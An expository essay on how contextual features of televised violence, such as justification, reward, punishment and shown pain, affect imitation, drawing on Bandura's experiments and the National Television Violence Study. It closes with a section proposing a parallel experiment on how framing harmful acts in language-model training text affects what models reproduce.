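# How the context of violence on television affects imitation, and whether the same features matter in the text that trains language models

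## Why researchers ask how violence is shown, not only how much

Research on television violence examines whether people who watch violent acts on screen become more likely to behave aggressively. For several decades, researchers mainly asked whether violent programmes do any harm at all. By the 1990s, many had turned to contextual features, which are properties of a portrayal other than the violent act itself, such as its motive, its outcome or who commits it. A parallel question has since come up about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they learn from enormous collections of text in which people do terrible things and may be presented as heroes or criminals.

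Two films could show the same attack, in which one man corners another in a car park and beats him unconscious. Anyone counting violent acts would score the films equally. In the first film, the attacker is a character the audience has followed and liked for an hour, the victim had murdered the attacker's brother, and the attacker drives home to grateful friends. In the second, the quarrel was over a parking space. The camera stays with the victim in hospital, the attacker's family rejects him, and a court sends him to prison.

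Few researchers in the field would expect violence to have the same effect regardless of how it is shown. Kunkel (2007), in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children*, testimony to a US Senate committee, described most television violence as "glamorized", meaning that attractive and often justified characters commit it without remorse or penalty, and as "sanitized", meaning that the victims' injuries look milder than they would be in reality. Kunkel said that such violence puts children at much greater risk than violence that brings suffering to its victims or trouble to its perpetrators. Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, a master's thesis, illustrated the contrast with two films, *The Terminator* and *Schindler's List*. Because these films differ in almost every way, a difference in their effects would not show which feature was responsible. To identify the feature,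 an experimenter has to keep the violent act the same and change one thing about its context.

The amount of violence on television is also hard to measure. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2000 literature survey, *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, cites published counts ranging from 5.4 to 38 violent acts an hour, largely because some researchers include verbal aggression, accidents and threats while others do not. The same survey describes a Canadian study of a town that had just received television. Children there became more aggressive over two years, while children in two comparison towns that already had television did not. Yet children in the comparison town with only the public channel were about as aggressive as those in the town that also received American channels, which carried more violence. The amount of violence may therefore matter less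 than its kind, or something about television other than violence may have caused the increase in the first town.

In *Measuring television violence*, Kunkel, Wilson and colleagues (1995) announced a project that would record each violent act and its context, to separate gratuitous violence from violence in socially constructive programmes. The project became the National Television Violence Study, whose staff drew up a list of contextual features based on earlier experiments.

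In statistical terms, the prediction is that contextual features are moderators. A moderator is a variable that makes an effect stronger or weaker. Suppose the effect of a violent film is the average aggression of people who have just watched it, minus the average aggression of people who watched a non-violent film:

$$E(c) = \text{aggression after violence in context } c \;-\; \text{aggression after a non-violent film}$$

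Justification is a moderator if $E(\text{justified})$ differs from $E(\text{unjustified})$, even if neither is zero. *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2003), a review by eight researchers who regard the harm from media violence as settled, reports no known evidence that any moderator protects viewers completely. The film with the prison sentence might still leave its audience more aggressive than a nonviolent film would.

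### How watching turns into doing

The reasons for expecting context to matter come mostly from the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of observational learning, which is learning by watching what other people do and what happens to them. Bandura called the person being watched the "model"; the term here is "performer", to avoid confusion with language models. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) divided the process into attention, memory, ability and motivation, all of which a viewer needs in order to imitate.

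Attention depends partly on who the performer is. People seek out performers with "interesting and winsome qualities", as Bandura put it, and ignore dull ones even when they are skilled. Viewers should therefore watch an attractive perpetrator, meaning an attacker they like or admire, more closely than a repellent one. People also watch more carefully when they know that a performer's methods work. But television holds attention so well that these differences may matter less. When children watched a screen intently in a darkened room, they later imitated just as much whether or not the experimenters had promised a reward for correct imitation.

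Viewers must then remember what they notice, which they do by turning events into images and words. Someone who watches another person walk through a maze will recall the route better as a string of letters for right and left turns, R-L-R-R-L, than as a picture. Mentally rehearsing the sequence also helps, which matters for violence because most people have no chance to practise it. Contextual features affect memory only indirectly. For example, viewers who expect an act to be rewarded have a reason to rehearse it.

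The ability to imitate violence depends least on how a film presents it. A small child may know how to drive a car but be too short to reach the controls. Simpler kinds of aggression, such as punching someone, take little skill, so lack of ability is hardly an obstacle to imitating them.

Most of the features should affect viewers' motivation to imitate what they have seen. Bandura distinguished acquisition, which is learning how to reproduce an observed act, from performance, which is doing it. He argued that people can learn by watching alone, since someone who has watched another person solve a maze can recite the turns. Earlier theorists had held that people learn by imitation only if they perform the act and are rewarded for it. In a 1965 experiment, Bandura also found that once children were offered a reward, they readily reproduced acts they had seen but had not imitated before. A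 viewer who does not imitate violence may therefore still have learnt how to do it.

Bandura (2001), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, listed three incentives that determine whether people act on what they learn: the consequences they experience themselves, the consequences they see others experience, and their own approval or disapproval of what they do. Seeing an attacker rewarded or punished gives viewers reason to expect that aggression will bring the same result. Viewers who see a new act punished still learn the act, along with the reason to avoid it.

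Most people refrain from hurting others partly because they would think badly of themselves afterwards. Bandura argued that a moral reason removes this restraint and can even make a person proud of an act he would once have condemned. Justified violence, which a film presents as morally warranted, for example as self-defence or deserved retaliation, offers viewers such a reason. The weakening of restraints that normally stop someone from acting aggressively is called disinhibition. Heroes may contribute to it separately from their appeal, because when a superhero beats evil by force and everyone approves, viewers may conclude that other people will tolerate force. Hiding the victim's pain should have a similar effect, because people have less cause to reproach themselves for harm they cannot see.

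Realism and humour fit the scheme less well. Realism plausibly matters when viewers judge whether they would face the same consequences as the character, which is hard to tell from a cartoon. Humour may make the harm seem trivial.

Bandura thought that viewers can learn a rule from several examples and apply it to new cases, and that exact copying is only a small part of this learning. Someone who has watched a dozen characters take revenge may conclude that a wronged man is entitled to hit back, and act on that idea years later in an argument with a neighbour. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar process in which children acquire "scripts", stored rules for interpreting and handling a situation such as a quarrel.

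There are other possible explanations besides observational learning. Violent scenes can briefly bring aggressive ideas to mind, an effect psychologists call priming, and the mere sight of a weapon may be enough to cause it. Exciting scenes raise the heart rate, and people in that state may react more strongly to a provocation, whatever they have just learnt. If the avenger's film is more exciting than the courtroom one, its audience might behave more aggressively even if nobody drew a moral from it.

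### What the experiments count as aggression

Psychologists define aggression as any behaviour intended to harm another person. Experimenters cannot ethically provoke real assaults, so they measure substitutes. With children, they often leave the child in a room with a Bobo doll, a large inflatable figure, and record how much the child hits it. With students and other adults, they often have someone annoy the participant, then let the participant give that person supposed electric shocks, and record the number or strength of the shocks. In surveys, researchers ask classmates which children hit, threaten or spread stories about others, and compare the answers with what those children watch.

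These measures are all imperfect substitutes for real violence. A child who hits a doll isn't hurting a person and may be playing. According to the Federal Trade Commission's survey, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman suspects that young participants do what they think the researcher wants, so they hit something after watching a film of people hitting each other. Participants giving shocks usually know that nobody can retaliate. Peer ratings come from ordinary life, but they cannot by themselves show whether violent programmes made a child aggressive or an aggressive child chose violent programmes. Anderson and colleagues answer that people who score high on one mild laboratory measure tend to score high on others, and on more serious aggression outside the laboratory. This reasonably supports using the measures to judge how aggressive a person is, but it is weaker evidence that a film which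 makes children punch a doll more often would also make them punch each other more often in a playground.

### The same question about training text

A language model is a program containing a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training consists of running the program over existing text and adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the quantity that training reduces is

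$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, the real next token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the program gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the program gave it a probability of one in a hundred. To write, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Pretraining is a model's first training, on a very large body of text from websites, books and other sources. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set, such as examples of helpful answers. Harmful material can enter at either stage, and a developer who does not want to delete it can change its context in two ways. Annotation adds a label, warning or comment but leaves the passage unchanged. The car-park beating, for example, would stay word for word, with a note above it identifying it as a crime. Rewriting changes the text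 itself, for example its motive, outcome or characters. A rewrite of the same scene could remove the murdered brother and have the attacker go to prison. For television, the nearest equivalents are a warning before the programme and a new edit of it.

The position of the change matters in a way that it does not for human viewers, because in the formula each token's probability depends only on the text before it. A warning placed before the beating can alter how the model predicts the words of the beating, but a later passage about the attacker's imprisonment only adds its own terms to the sum and leaves the terms for the beating unchanged. Training on that passage might still change what the model writes elsewhere, but only indirectly, through the parameters it uses for all text. The formula also contains nothing like Bandura's motivation. A viewer can learn an act and decide against it,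 whereas anything that works as restraint in a model trained purely on prediction must itself come from learning to predict text.

Researchers could test the same question in language models by training identical copies of one model on different documents. The first copy would be trained on documents that contain a harmful act in a favourable context or with no comment. The second would be trained on the same number of documents, with the same act in the same words, but with a warning, a condemned attacker or a bad outcome. Both copies would then be given the same prompts, with no trace of the warning or the story, to test whether the second reproduces the act less. Reproducing the act means producing the harmful content or behaviour itself, not just knowing about it or describing it. A third copy, trained on documents without the act, would serve as the control, as the non-violent film does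 in experiments with viewers.

The comparison only works if the act stays the same. If a rewrite turns the beating into a shove, the experimenter can't attribute a drop in beatings in the model's output to context. The experimenter should also ask each copy of the model to describe the act and say what is wrong with it. A copy that cannot do this may just have learnt less, but if it can and still does not reproduce the act, that would be the closest equivalent in a language model to acquisition without performance.

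## The National Television Violence Study

The National Television Violence Study ran from 1994 to 1997 and was the largest study of television content up to that time. The National Cable Television Association, the trade body for American cable companies, paid for it. Its grant was $3.3 million, according to the newsletter of the communication department at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). Researchers there worked with colleagues at the universities of Texas, Wisconsin and North Carolina, and with a council that included doctors, criminologists, law enforcement officers and parents.

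The cable industry funded the study, which gives reason to question its independence. Kunkel (2001), testifying to the Senate about media ratings, called it "truly independent", but Kunkel had been one of its senior researchers and was hardly a neutral judge. The results are better evidence of independence, because little in them favoured the sponsor. *Prime-time television* (Smith, Nathanson and Wilson, 2002) compared types of channel and found basic cable and the broadcast networks among the most problematic. Smith and Wilson had both worked on the study.

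Broadcasters still disputed the final report. Walsh (1998), in *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows*, noted that the report conflicted with network-funded research, which showed a steady decline in violent programmes on network television. The National Association of Broadcasters also pointed to a University of California, Los Angeles, study that found most of the graphic violence was on cable.

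The staff first reviewed earlier experiments to decide which contextual features to look for. The UCSB and Texas teams then recorded how often those features appeared on television. Others in the project studied ratings, warnings and anti-violence announcements.

### The predictions

According to *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, the staff found 80 experiments that varied a contextual feature and measured the result. They used these experiments to predict how each feature would change three kinds of harm: learning aggression, which covers attitudes as well as behaviour; exaggerated fear of becoming a victim; and desensitization, which means growing callous towards victims of real violence.

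| Contextual feature | Learning aggression | Fear | Desensitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive perpetrator | Raises | – | – |
| Attractive victim | – | Raises | – |
| Justified violence | Raises | – | – |
| Unjustified violence | Lowers | Raises | – |
| Conventional weapons | Raises | – | – |
| Extensive or graphic violence | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| Realistic violence | Raises | Raises | – |
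| Rewards | Raises | Raises | – |
| Punishments | Lowers | Lowers | – |
| Signs of pain and harm | Lowers | – | – |
| Humour | Raises | – | Raises |

A dash means that the staff either saw no relationship or found too little research to predict one. The Federal Trade Commission's online copy of this table keeps the arrows in each row but not their columns. Hwang's list of features that raise the risk of learning supports most of the first column. The other entries are placed according to the most likely reading of the arrows, so their placement is less certain.

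Most of the learning column follows from Bandura's account of motivation, but the fear column needs a different explanation. A viewer who likes the victim shares some of the victim's distress, and an attack without a reason could happen to anyone. One feature can therefore reduce one harm and increase another. For example, these predictions imply that showing only senseless attacks would make viewers less likely to imitate violence but more fearful.

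The table's entries for gore and pain are hard to combine. Graphic violence should increase learning and signs of pain should reduce it, but a film that shows a wound in close-up will usually show the wounded person suffering too. The abstract of *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) treats the rarity of explicit violence as good news, while Kunkel complained to senators that television hides the harm. Both judgements are consistent with the table, which predicts the direction of each effect but not its size. Nobody could therefore use it to work out whether a bloodier version of a scene would be more or less risky overall.

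They are also less certain than a table makes them look. *Media Violence*, an appendix to the US Surgeon General's 2001 report on youth violence, found only limited evidence that features of the content change the effect, and noted that few studies had tested for this. It found much clearer evidence that viewers who are already aggressive react more strongly. Staff of the National Television Violence Study warned that the same graphic scene might frighten one person and make another aggressive.

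### How the researchers coded television

Agreeing on a definition of violence was the hardest part of the project, according to the UCSB newsletter. The researchers settled on any overt depiction of physical force, or of a credible threat of it, intended to physically harm a living being or group. They also counted some scenes that show only the result of violence, such as a detective finding a body after an unseen murder. They didn't count insults or earthquakes. Hwang considers this definition conservative and points out that it matches the kind of violence most experimenters have shown their participants. The match is important because predictions from experiments on punching and shooting might not apply to insults.

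The coders worked at three levels, the smallest of which was the interaction. An interaction is a particular perpetrator doing a particular type of act to a particular target, and a change in any of these starts a new one. If a man punches a guard and the guard then punches him, the coder records two interactions. For each interaction, coders recorded the reason for the violence, whether the plot presented it as morally right, what weapon the attacker used, and how much pain and injury the victim showed. They also estimated how badly the same act would injure an average-sized person in real life. If the estimated injury was worse than the one shown on screen, the researchers classed the harm as unrealistic.

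A scene is a series of related violent acts without a significant break. For each scene, coders recorded blood and gore, humour, rewards and punishments. A reward could be money, another character's praise or the attacker's own satisfaction. A punishment could be remorse, criticism, a non-violent penalty such as arrest, or a third party's use of force to stop the attacker.

Finally, coders judged the programme as a whole. They recorded whether its events could happen in the real world, whether it showed lasting consequences, and whether it had an anti-violence theme. A programme had such a theme if it presented alternatives to violence, if its main characters repeatedly discussed the damage violence does, if it emphasised pain and suffering, or if punishments for violence clearly outweighed rewards throughout. Edward Donnerstein, one of the UCSB researchers, gave the film *South Central*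 as an example. It contains many violent acts, so a simple count would have put it among the worst programmes, but the coders classed it as anti-violence.

For the first year's sample, the researchers randomly selected programmes over 20 weeks from the 23 most-watched broadcast and cable channels, between six in the morning and eleven at night. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* reports a total of 2,693 programmes and about 2,500 hours, close to the 2,737 hours that 23 channels fill in a week between those times. The third-year sample was a composite week, in which one Monday evening programme might date from November and the next from March, so an unusual event in a single week could not distort the result much. All the third-year recordings came from Los Angeles, and the channels ranged from the four big networks and public television to Nickelodeon, MTV and HBO.

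The digest *Television Violence* notes that the study covered entertainment and so left out most news. The study's figures therefore don't include the real violence a child would see by watching the evening news every day. This omission matters because heavy reporting of violent events may cause at least a short-term rise in crime, according to research cited in the Federal Trade Commission's review.

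Undergraduates did the coding. Hwang reports that 56 of them coded the third year's programmes, after about 40 hours of classes and 20 hours of practice. The researchers checked their consistency by having them all code the same 20 programmes. In a typical test, 68% of the coders came within a fifth of the most common count of interactions, and 78% came within a fifth of the most common count of scenes. With this much disagreement, any figure for violent acts per hour is approximate.

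Coders mostly agreed on how to describe violence once they had agreed on what to count. On a scale where 1 is perfect, median agreement was 0.91 for whether violence was justified and 0.90 for humour, but only 0.74 for whether a character was good or bad and 0.70 for how much pain the victim showed. Agreement about anti-violence themes was perfect, though such themes are so rare that coders could agree on most programmes by marking them absent.

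### What the coders found

Some of the percentages below are shares of scenes, and others are shares of programmes. The two can differ because one violent film can contain dozens of violent scenes.

| What the coders recorded | Share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some violence | 60% | About 10,000 programmes over three years | Kunkel |
| A lethal act | 53% | Violent programmes | Kunkel |
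| An attractive perpetrator | More than a third | All violence | Kunkel |
| No punishment within the scene | 73% | Violent scenes, first year | UCSB |
| No pain | 58% | Interactions in which violence takes place | *Media Violence* |
| No injury | 47% | Interactions in which violence takes place | *Media Violence* |
| Unrealistic harm | 40% | Interactions in which violence takes place | *Media Violence* |
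| No blood or gore | 86% | Violent scenes | *Media Violence* |
| Humour | Just over 40% | Interactions with a good or bad attacker, third year | Hwang |
| No long-term consequences | 84% | Violent programmes, first year | UCSB |
| An anti-violence theme | 4% | Violent programmes, first year | UCSB |

According to Kunkel, the study's main measures changed by no more than a percentage point or two from year to year. The total number of violent acts is less certain. Kunkel told senators that a week of television on the 23 channels contained about 6,000 violent interactions, whereas Hwang puts the third-year total at 16,000. The two figures cannot be counts of the same unit, and Hwang's is more credible because the thesis analyses nearly 12,000 individual interactions from that year.

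The figure for attractive perpetrators also depends on who counts as attractive. Hwang cites 28% of third-year interactions, counting characters whom the coders judged good or a mixture of good and bad. This is lower than Kunkel's "more than a third".

The 73% figure counts scenes in which violence goes unpunished, but many of the attackers are punished later. By the end of the programme, bad characters had been punished in 62% of cases and good characters in only 15%. An adult can connect an arrest in the last five minutes with a beating in the first ten, but a small child may not, and could still see the beating as unpunished. Good characters are a problem for viewers of any age because, on these figures, they are seldom punished at all.

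The content analysis involved no viewers, so it could not find that any portrayal had harmed anyone. The coders recorded whether scenes had features that other researchers' experiments had linked to aggression. If the link for humour, for example, turned out to be wrong, the 40% would still describe television accurately, but it would no longer be evidence of danger. Donnerstein therefore went too far when he said the study's most important finding was that it could tell potentially harmful violence from violence that is not.

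The figures don't measure exposure either. A programme on a cable channel at dawn counts as much as a hit evening series that far more people watch.

### High-risk portrayals

The researchers used the term "high-risk portrayal" for violence that combines several of the features thought to promote imitation: the attacker is attractive, the violence seems justified, it goes unpunished, it does the victim little visible harm, and it seems realistic to the viewer. The Federal Trade Commission's summary of the riskiest programmes also lists humour as a feature.

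The definition depends on the viewer's age because it includes realism. For older children and teenagers, the researchers treated fantasy and cartoon violence as too unrealistic to qualify. Children under about seven have trouble telling fantasy from reality, so for them a cartoon can meet the definition as easily as a police drama. Walsh reported that many cartoons did meet it, and Barbara Wilson of UCSB said this put young children at increased risk of imitating them.

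*UW prof finds TV ratings don't always alert parents* (Wolff, 1998) describes a cartoon that shows how the coding works. A dog hits a cat with a dustbin lid in a dispute over a stolen slab of meat. The cat jumps up unhurt, finds a baseball bat and clubs the dog. The dog pushes the lumps on its head back down and chases the cat.

The scene has at least two interactions under the codebook, and perhaps a third if the chase is a credible threat. The dog attacks for personal gain, so its blow is unjustified. The cat is retaliating, which a coder could reasonably accept as justified. The harm is unrealistic in both cases, because a blow to the head with a bat could kill a person, but the cat shows no injury and the dog shows only a mild one. The scene has humour but no gore. It also has no punishment, even though each animal gets hit for hitting the other, because under the codebook, violence counts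 as punishment only when it comes from someone other than the victim.

If the cat is a likeable character, its blow meets every condition for a high-risk portrayal when the viewer is five, but fails the realism condition when the viewer is twelve. Coders may disagree about whether the cat is likeable, since a character's goodness was one of the judgements on which they agreed least.

The definition of a high-risk portrayal misses some scenes that the researchers found alarming. In his 2001 testimony, Kunkel used a scene from the cartoon *Beast Wars*, which the industry had rated suitable for children seven and over, as an example of violence likely to encourage aggression in children. Hunters in a helicopter shoot at animals below and cheerfully exclaim that they love prey that cannot shoot back. The scene would not count as a high-risk portrayal, however funny and free of consequences the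 shooting looked, because the hunters have no moral excuse for it.

The table of predictions treats each feature separately, so it does not show whether their effects add up. Viewers who like an attacker might forgive any violence, in which case a good reason for it would make little difference. Or a good reason might matter only when the attacker is likeable. The researchers' assumption that more risky features mean more risk is plausible, but testing it would take experiments that vary two or more features at once and compare every combination.

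The perpetrator's age adds to the concern about children's television. *Engaging in violence on American television* (Wilson, Colvin and Smith, 2002) compared child, teenage and adult perpetrators. The children were more often attractive than the adults, were punished less often and did their victims less harm. They also appeared disproportionately in programmes and on channels aimed at children, who may pay particular attention to characters of their own age.

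### Good characters who use violence

The study's published figures combined purely good characters with those who were both good and bad. In a thesis using the third-year data, Hwang separated them. The thesis compares 4,731 interactions in which the attacker was good, meaning benevolent and concerned for others, with 7,200 in which the attacker was bad. Hwang called the good attackers "prosocial perpetrators" and left out mixed and neutral characters. Stacy Smith, who had worked on the original study, supervised the thesis, so it is a closer look at the same data and not an outside check.

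Good characters used violence less often than bad ones, at 1.83 interactions an hour compared with 2.78. The coders judged 64% of good characters' violence justified, compared with 5% for bad characters. Good characters were protecting a life in 57% of cases, compared with 6% for bad characters.

Multiplying these shares shows that the risky features often occur together. Justified acts make up about 29% of the interactions that Hwang compared, and good characters are the attackers in about 40%. If the two features were unrelated, roughly 11% of interactions would have both. The actual share is about 25%, which means that good characters commit nearly nine in ten of the justified acts.

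One explanation is that writers give heroes good reasons to fight. Another is that the codes for a good character and for justified violence overlap. A coder who sees a character save a hostage will probably mark the character as good and the violence as justified on the same evidence. Either way, it would be hard to use surveys of what people watch to separate the influence of a likeable attacker from that of a good cause, because viewers rarely see one without the other.

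Other differences were small. With almost 12,000 interactions, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Hwang disregarded any below five percentage points. Good characters were slightly more likely to fight with their own bodies (41% against 36%), which matters because children can easily copy a kick. They were also slightly more likely to appear in a realistic setting (58% against 52%). Gore and humour hardly differed.

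Rewards and punishments within the scene did not differ between good and bad characters, which seems to contradict the first-year finding that bad characters are punished four times as often as good ones. Both results could hold if villains are usually punished at the end of the story. A viewer who sees only part of a programme might then notice no difference in how heroes and villains fare.

In children's programmes, violence was about twice as frequent, at 3.31 interactions an hour for good characters and 5.86 for bad ones. Heroes' violence in these programmes caused extreme injury on screen more often than villains' violence did (11% of cases against 6%), and it less often caused no injury. Hwang thought this might teach children that violence has bad results and so reduce the risk. In prime time, heroes were instead more likely than villains to leave their victims apparently unhurt (39%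 against 32%).

Hwang also estimated that a child who watches three hours of television a day sees about 2,000 violent acts by good characters a year, based on 1.83 interactions an hour. The estimate assumes that children watch an average mixture of all 23 channels, which few do. A child who watched only cartoons would see many more, and one who watched only nature programmes might see almost none.

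Hwang cites an older count, in which Potter and Ware in 1987 judged 97% of heroes' violence in network prime time to be justified and 92% to be rewarded. Hwang's figure for justified violence by good characters in prime time is lower, at 68%. Television may have changed in the decade between the two counts, but they also used different definitions of violence and different types of character.

### Prime time twenty years later

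Riddle and Martins (2021) avoided that problem by using the original codebook and sampling procedures. They coded 765 prime-time programmes and films on 21 broadcast and cable networks. The share containing violence had risen slightly since the 1990s. Programmes saturated with violence had increased more, apparently because cable channels were showing more very violent films in the evening.

Riddle and Martins found that violence had negative consequences slightly more often than before, but the overwhelming majority of violent programmes still had no anti-violence theme. If films account for most of the increase, it may reflect cable channels' scheduling choices more than how television writers portray violence. The update covers only prime time, so it cannot show whether the daytime cartoons that worried the original researchers have changed. It also excludes streaming services.

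## Experiments on reward, punishment and the victim's pain

The prediction that viewers imitate rewarded violence more than punished violence goes back to experiments that Albert Bandura and his colleagues ran with young children in the 1960s. Less evidence supports the prediction that signs of the victim's pain discourage imitation, and some of that evidence is unpublished.

### One attack with three endings

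In his 1965 experiment, Bandura showed children a film in which an adult attacks a Bobo doll, with one of three endings. An online textbook from Texas Wesleyan University gives some of the dialogue. In one ending, a second adult calls the attacker a "strong champion" and gives the attacker sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult calls the attacker a "big bully" and spanks the attacker with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nothing happens to the attacker.

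Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. Children who had seen the spanking imitated the attacker less than the other two groups did. In *Mass Media and Violence* (1969), Richard Goranson reviewed the research for the US National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence. He noted that children who had seen no consequences were almost as aggressive as those who had seen the reward.

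The experimenters then asked every child to show what the adult had done, and offered a treat for each act the child reproduced. According to *Albert Bandura*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at El Paso, the treats were stickers and juice, and all three groups now imitated equal amounts of aggression. Goranson reports roughly twice as many imitative acts as in free play.

The second test separates acquisition from performance. Roughly speaking,

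$$\text{acts performed} = \text{acts learnt} \times \text{share the child is willing to perform}.$$

A low score in free play doesn't show whether a child failed to learn the acts or held back, because a child who has learnt four acts and performs half of them scores the same as one who has learnt two and performs both. The treats were supposed to make every child willing, so that the score would depend only on learning. Since the groups then scored the same, the children who had seen the spanking must have learnt about as much as the others and held back more in free play. Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others*, a textbook chapter, compares this with the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which an animal learns something, such as the layout of a maze, but doesn't use it until it has a reason to.

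The order of the two tests could have distorted the result, but probably not in Bandura's favour. Children who had seen the reward had already practised more of the acts in free play, which should have given them an advantage when they were offered treats, but they did no better than the other children.

The design did make equal learning likely, though. The children saw the attack before the ending, so the ending could not affect how closely they watched the attack. When a child knows from previous episodes of a television series that the hero always wins, that knowledge could affect how closely the child watches.

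Children can remember aggressive acts they have seen on film for a long time. In a 1965 experiment also covered in Goranson's review for the commission, Hicks tested children again after six months and then offered them incentives. They could still reproduce far more of the aggression than they had shown spontaneously. But they had had a chance to practise soon after the film, and Goranson noted that nobody knew how long children remember aggressive acts they have never tried.

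In Bandura's experiment, a few stickers were enough to undo the restraint the spanking had produced. But the stickers came with an adult's request, which also showed the child that nobody would be angry. The children may have lost their restraint because they wanted the stickers, because they felt safe, or both.

The playroom also made imitation easy because it contained the same sort of doll as the film. In a 1966 experiment that Goranson describes, Meyerson showed children filmed aggression and then put them in settings with a high, medium or low resemblance to the film. The children imitated more when the resemblance was closer. Outside the laboratory, a child may never encounter a situation much like the one on screen, so the number of imitative acts in Bandura's playroom doesn't show how often children would imitate the same film at home.

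### The winner the children disliked

Two years earlier, Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross had tested reward and punishment in *Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning* (1963). They randomly divided 40 boys and 40 girls from Stanford University's nursery school, with an average age of just over four, into four groups. One group watched a five-minute television programme in which a man was verbally and physically aggressive in a playroom and defeated another man. A second group watched a programme with the same aggression, but in which the aggressor was severely punished. Of the two control groups, one saw the two men play vigorously with the same toys but without aggression, and the other saw no programme.

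Each child then spent 20 minutes in a playroom while a hidden observer, who did not know which programme the child had seen, scored two types of aggression. Imitative aggression meant acts from the programme, such as lassoing the Bobo doll or hitting it with a baton. Non-imitative aggression meant other aggressive acts, such as slapping the doll or crashing the toy cars. A second observer also scored 11 of the children, and the two sets of scores agreed closely.

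Children who had seen the attacker win showed more imitative aggression than children in the other groups. Many children, especially girls, imitated very little, so the researchers used statistical tests based on the rank of each score, which a few very high scores cannot distort much. The most informative comparison is between the children who saw the attacker win and those who saw him punished, since both groups had watched the same acts. The control groups were bound to score low on imitation, because children are unlikely to think of lassoing a Bobo doll unless they have seen someone do it.

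The researchers also asked the children what they thought of the characters and which one they would rather be like. Some children disapproved of the winner but imitated him anyway. At least at the age of four, then, a child can copy someone he thinks is nasty because that person's methods work. This fits poorly with an idea Bandura later made part of his theory, that people hold back from acts they disapprove of.

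It also exposes a gap in the National Television Violence Study's definition of a high-risk portrayal, which requires an attractive attacker and so would exclude a villain whom every child dislikes but who gets what he wants. Goranson argued that children imitate partly to get rewards and avoid punishment, and cited Larsen's 1968 analysis of how characters in popular television programmes reached their goals. The characters used violence more than any other method, and socially disapproved methods succeeded more often than approved ones, particularly in children's programmes. If Goranson was right, television can reward violence by showing that it works, even if no character praises the attacker or gives him sweets.

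### Whether going unpunished counts as a reward

Coders for the National Television Violence Study found no punishment in nearly three quarters of violent scenes. That figure is much more alarming if unpunished violence encourages imitation as much as rewarded violence does, because most violent scenes on television would then carry the extra risk of imitation.

In Bandura's 1965 experiment, children who saw the attacker face no consequences imitated the attacker almost as much as those who saw the attacker rewarded. This supports the more worrying view that unpunished violence can encourage imitation. The 1963 experiment doesn't test this, because no one in it saw an attacker who was neither rewarded nor punished. Anderson and colleagues say only that unpunished violence "may" increase the learning of aggression, citing Bandura's 1965 experiment and one that Walters and Parke published in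 1964.

Walters and Parke measured resistance to deviation, which is how well a child keeps to a rule, rather than aggression. Some of the children first watched a film of someone else breaking a rule. Children who saw the rule-breaker rewarded broke the rule themselves more readily than children who saw no film. More surprisingly, so did children who saw the rule-breaker punished.

To explain this, Walters and Parke pointed to the children who had seen a version with no consequences. They suggested that consequences mainly signal to a child whether something is allowed in a particular setting. On this view, a child who sees someone break a rule and hears no objection may conclude that the rule does not matter much. Walters and Parke were already running another experiment with a version of the film in which a mother figure comes back and does not react. An adult who sees the offence and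 ignores it signals permission more clearly than one who never finds out. The television coders' figure for unpunished scenes includes both situations, although they may affect a child differently.

Bandura's 1965 experiment shows that a punished attack leads to less imitation than a rewarded one. It had no group that saw no aggression, so it can't show whether a film with a punished attack is as harmless as no film at all. In Walters and Parke's experiment, on a different kind of misbehaviour, the film with the punished rule-breaker led to more misbehaviour than no film.

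Few other researchers studied consequences to the performer in these years. In an appendix to *Television and Growing Up* (1971), the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior listed 18 experiments on children's imitation of aggression. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Bandura's 1965 experiment. Only two of the titles refer to what happens to the performer. These are the titles of the 1963 experiment by Bandura, Ross and Ross and a 1967 experiment in which Rosekrans and Hartup studied consistent and inconsistent consequences. Inconsistent consequences are closer to ordinary television, where an attacker may win a fight in one scene and lose his job in the next.

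The committee suspected that the amount of violence might matter less than whether it was approved, effective or punished, but concluded that social scientists could not yet say which of these features made a major difference. It had new experiments to draw on, including a series in which Leifer and Roberts re-edited whole television programmes. Three decades later, Anderson and colleagues were more confident that rewarded violence raises the risk of aggression. For this they cited mainly Bandura's experiments from the early 1960s, adding only a 1978 experiment by Lando and Donnerstein.

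### Points for running people over

In *The Effects of Reward and Punishment in Violent Video Games* (2005), Carnagey and Craig Anderson, who was also lead author of the 2003 review, tested reward and punishment on university students with three versions of the racing game *Carmageddon 2*. In the original version, players earned points for killing pedestrians and destroying opponents' cars. In the second, they lost points for hitting either. The third had no pedestrians and less aggressive opponents, and players scored only by passing checkpoints.

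The students played for 20 minutes, and the researchers measured a different result in each of three experiments. In the first, 75 students rated how hostile they felt. In the second, 66 students filled in incomplete words, some of which could become aggressive ones, such as "KI_ _", which can be "kiss" or "kill". In the third, 141 students wrote a short essay on abortion and then read one that took the opposite view, supposedly by another participant. They later competed in a reaction-time game in which the loser of each round heard a burst of noise, and they could choose how loud and long their opponent's noise would be. The computer had set the winner of each round in advance.

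| Average result | Points for killing | Points lost for killing | No killing possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile feelings, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 2.52 | 2.38 | 2.02 |
| Completed words that were aggressive | 21.0% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| Noise score (higher is more aggressive) | 177.0 | 125.0 | 116.9 |

Both violent versions made players more hostile than the non-violent race, but only the version that gave points for killing increased aggressive words and noise. The version that took points away did not differ significantly from the non-violent race on either measure.

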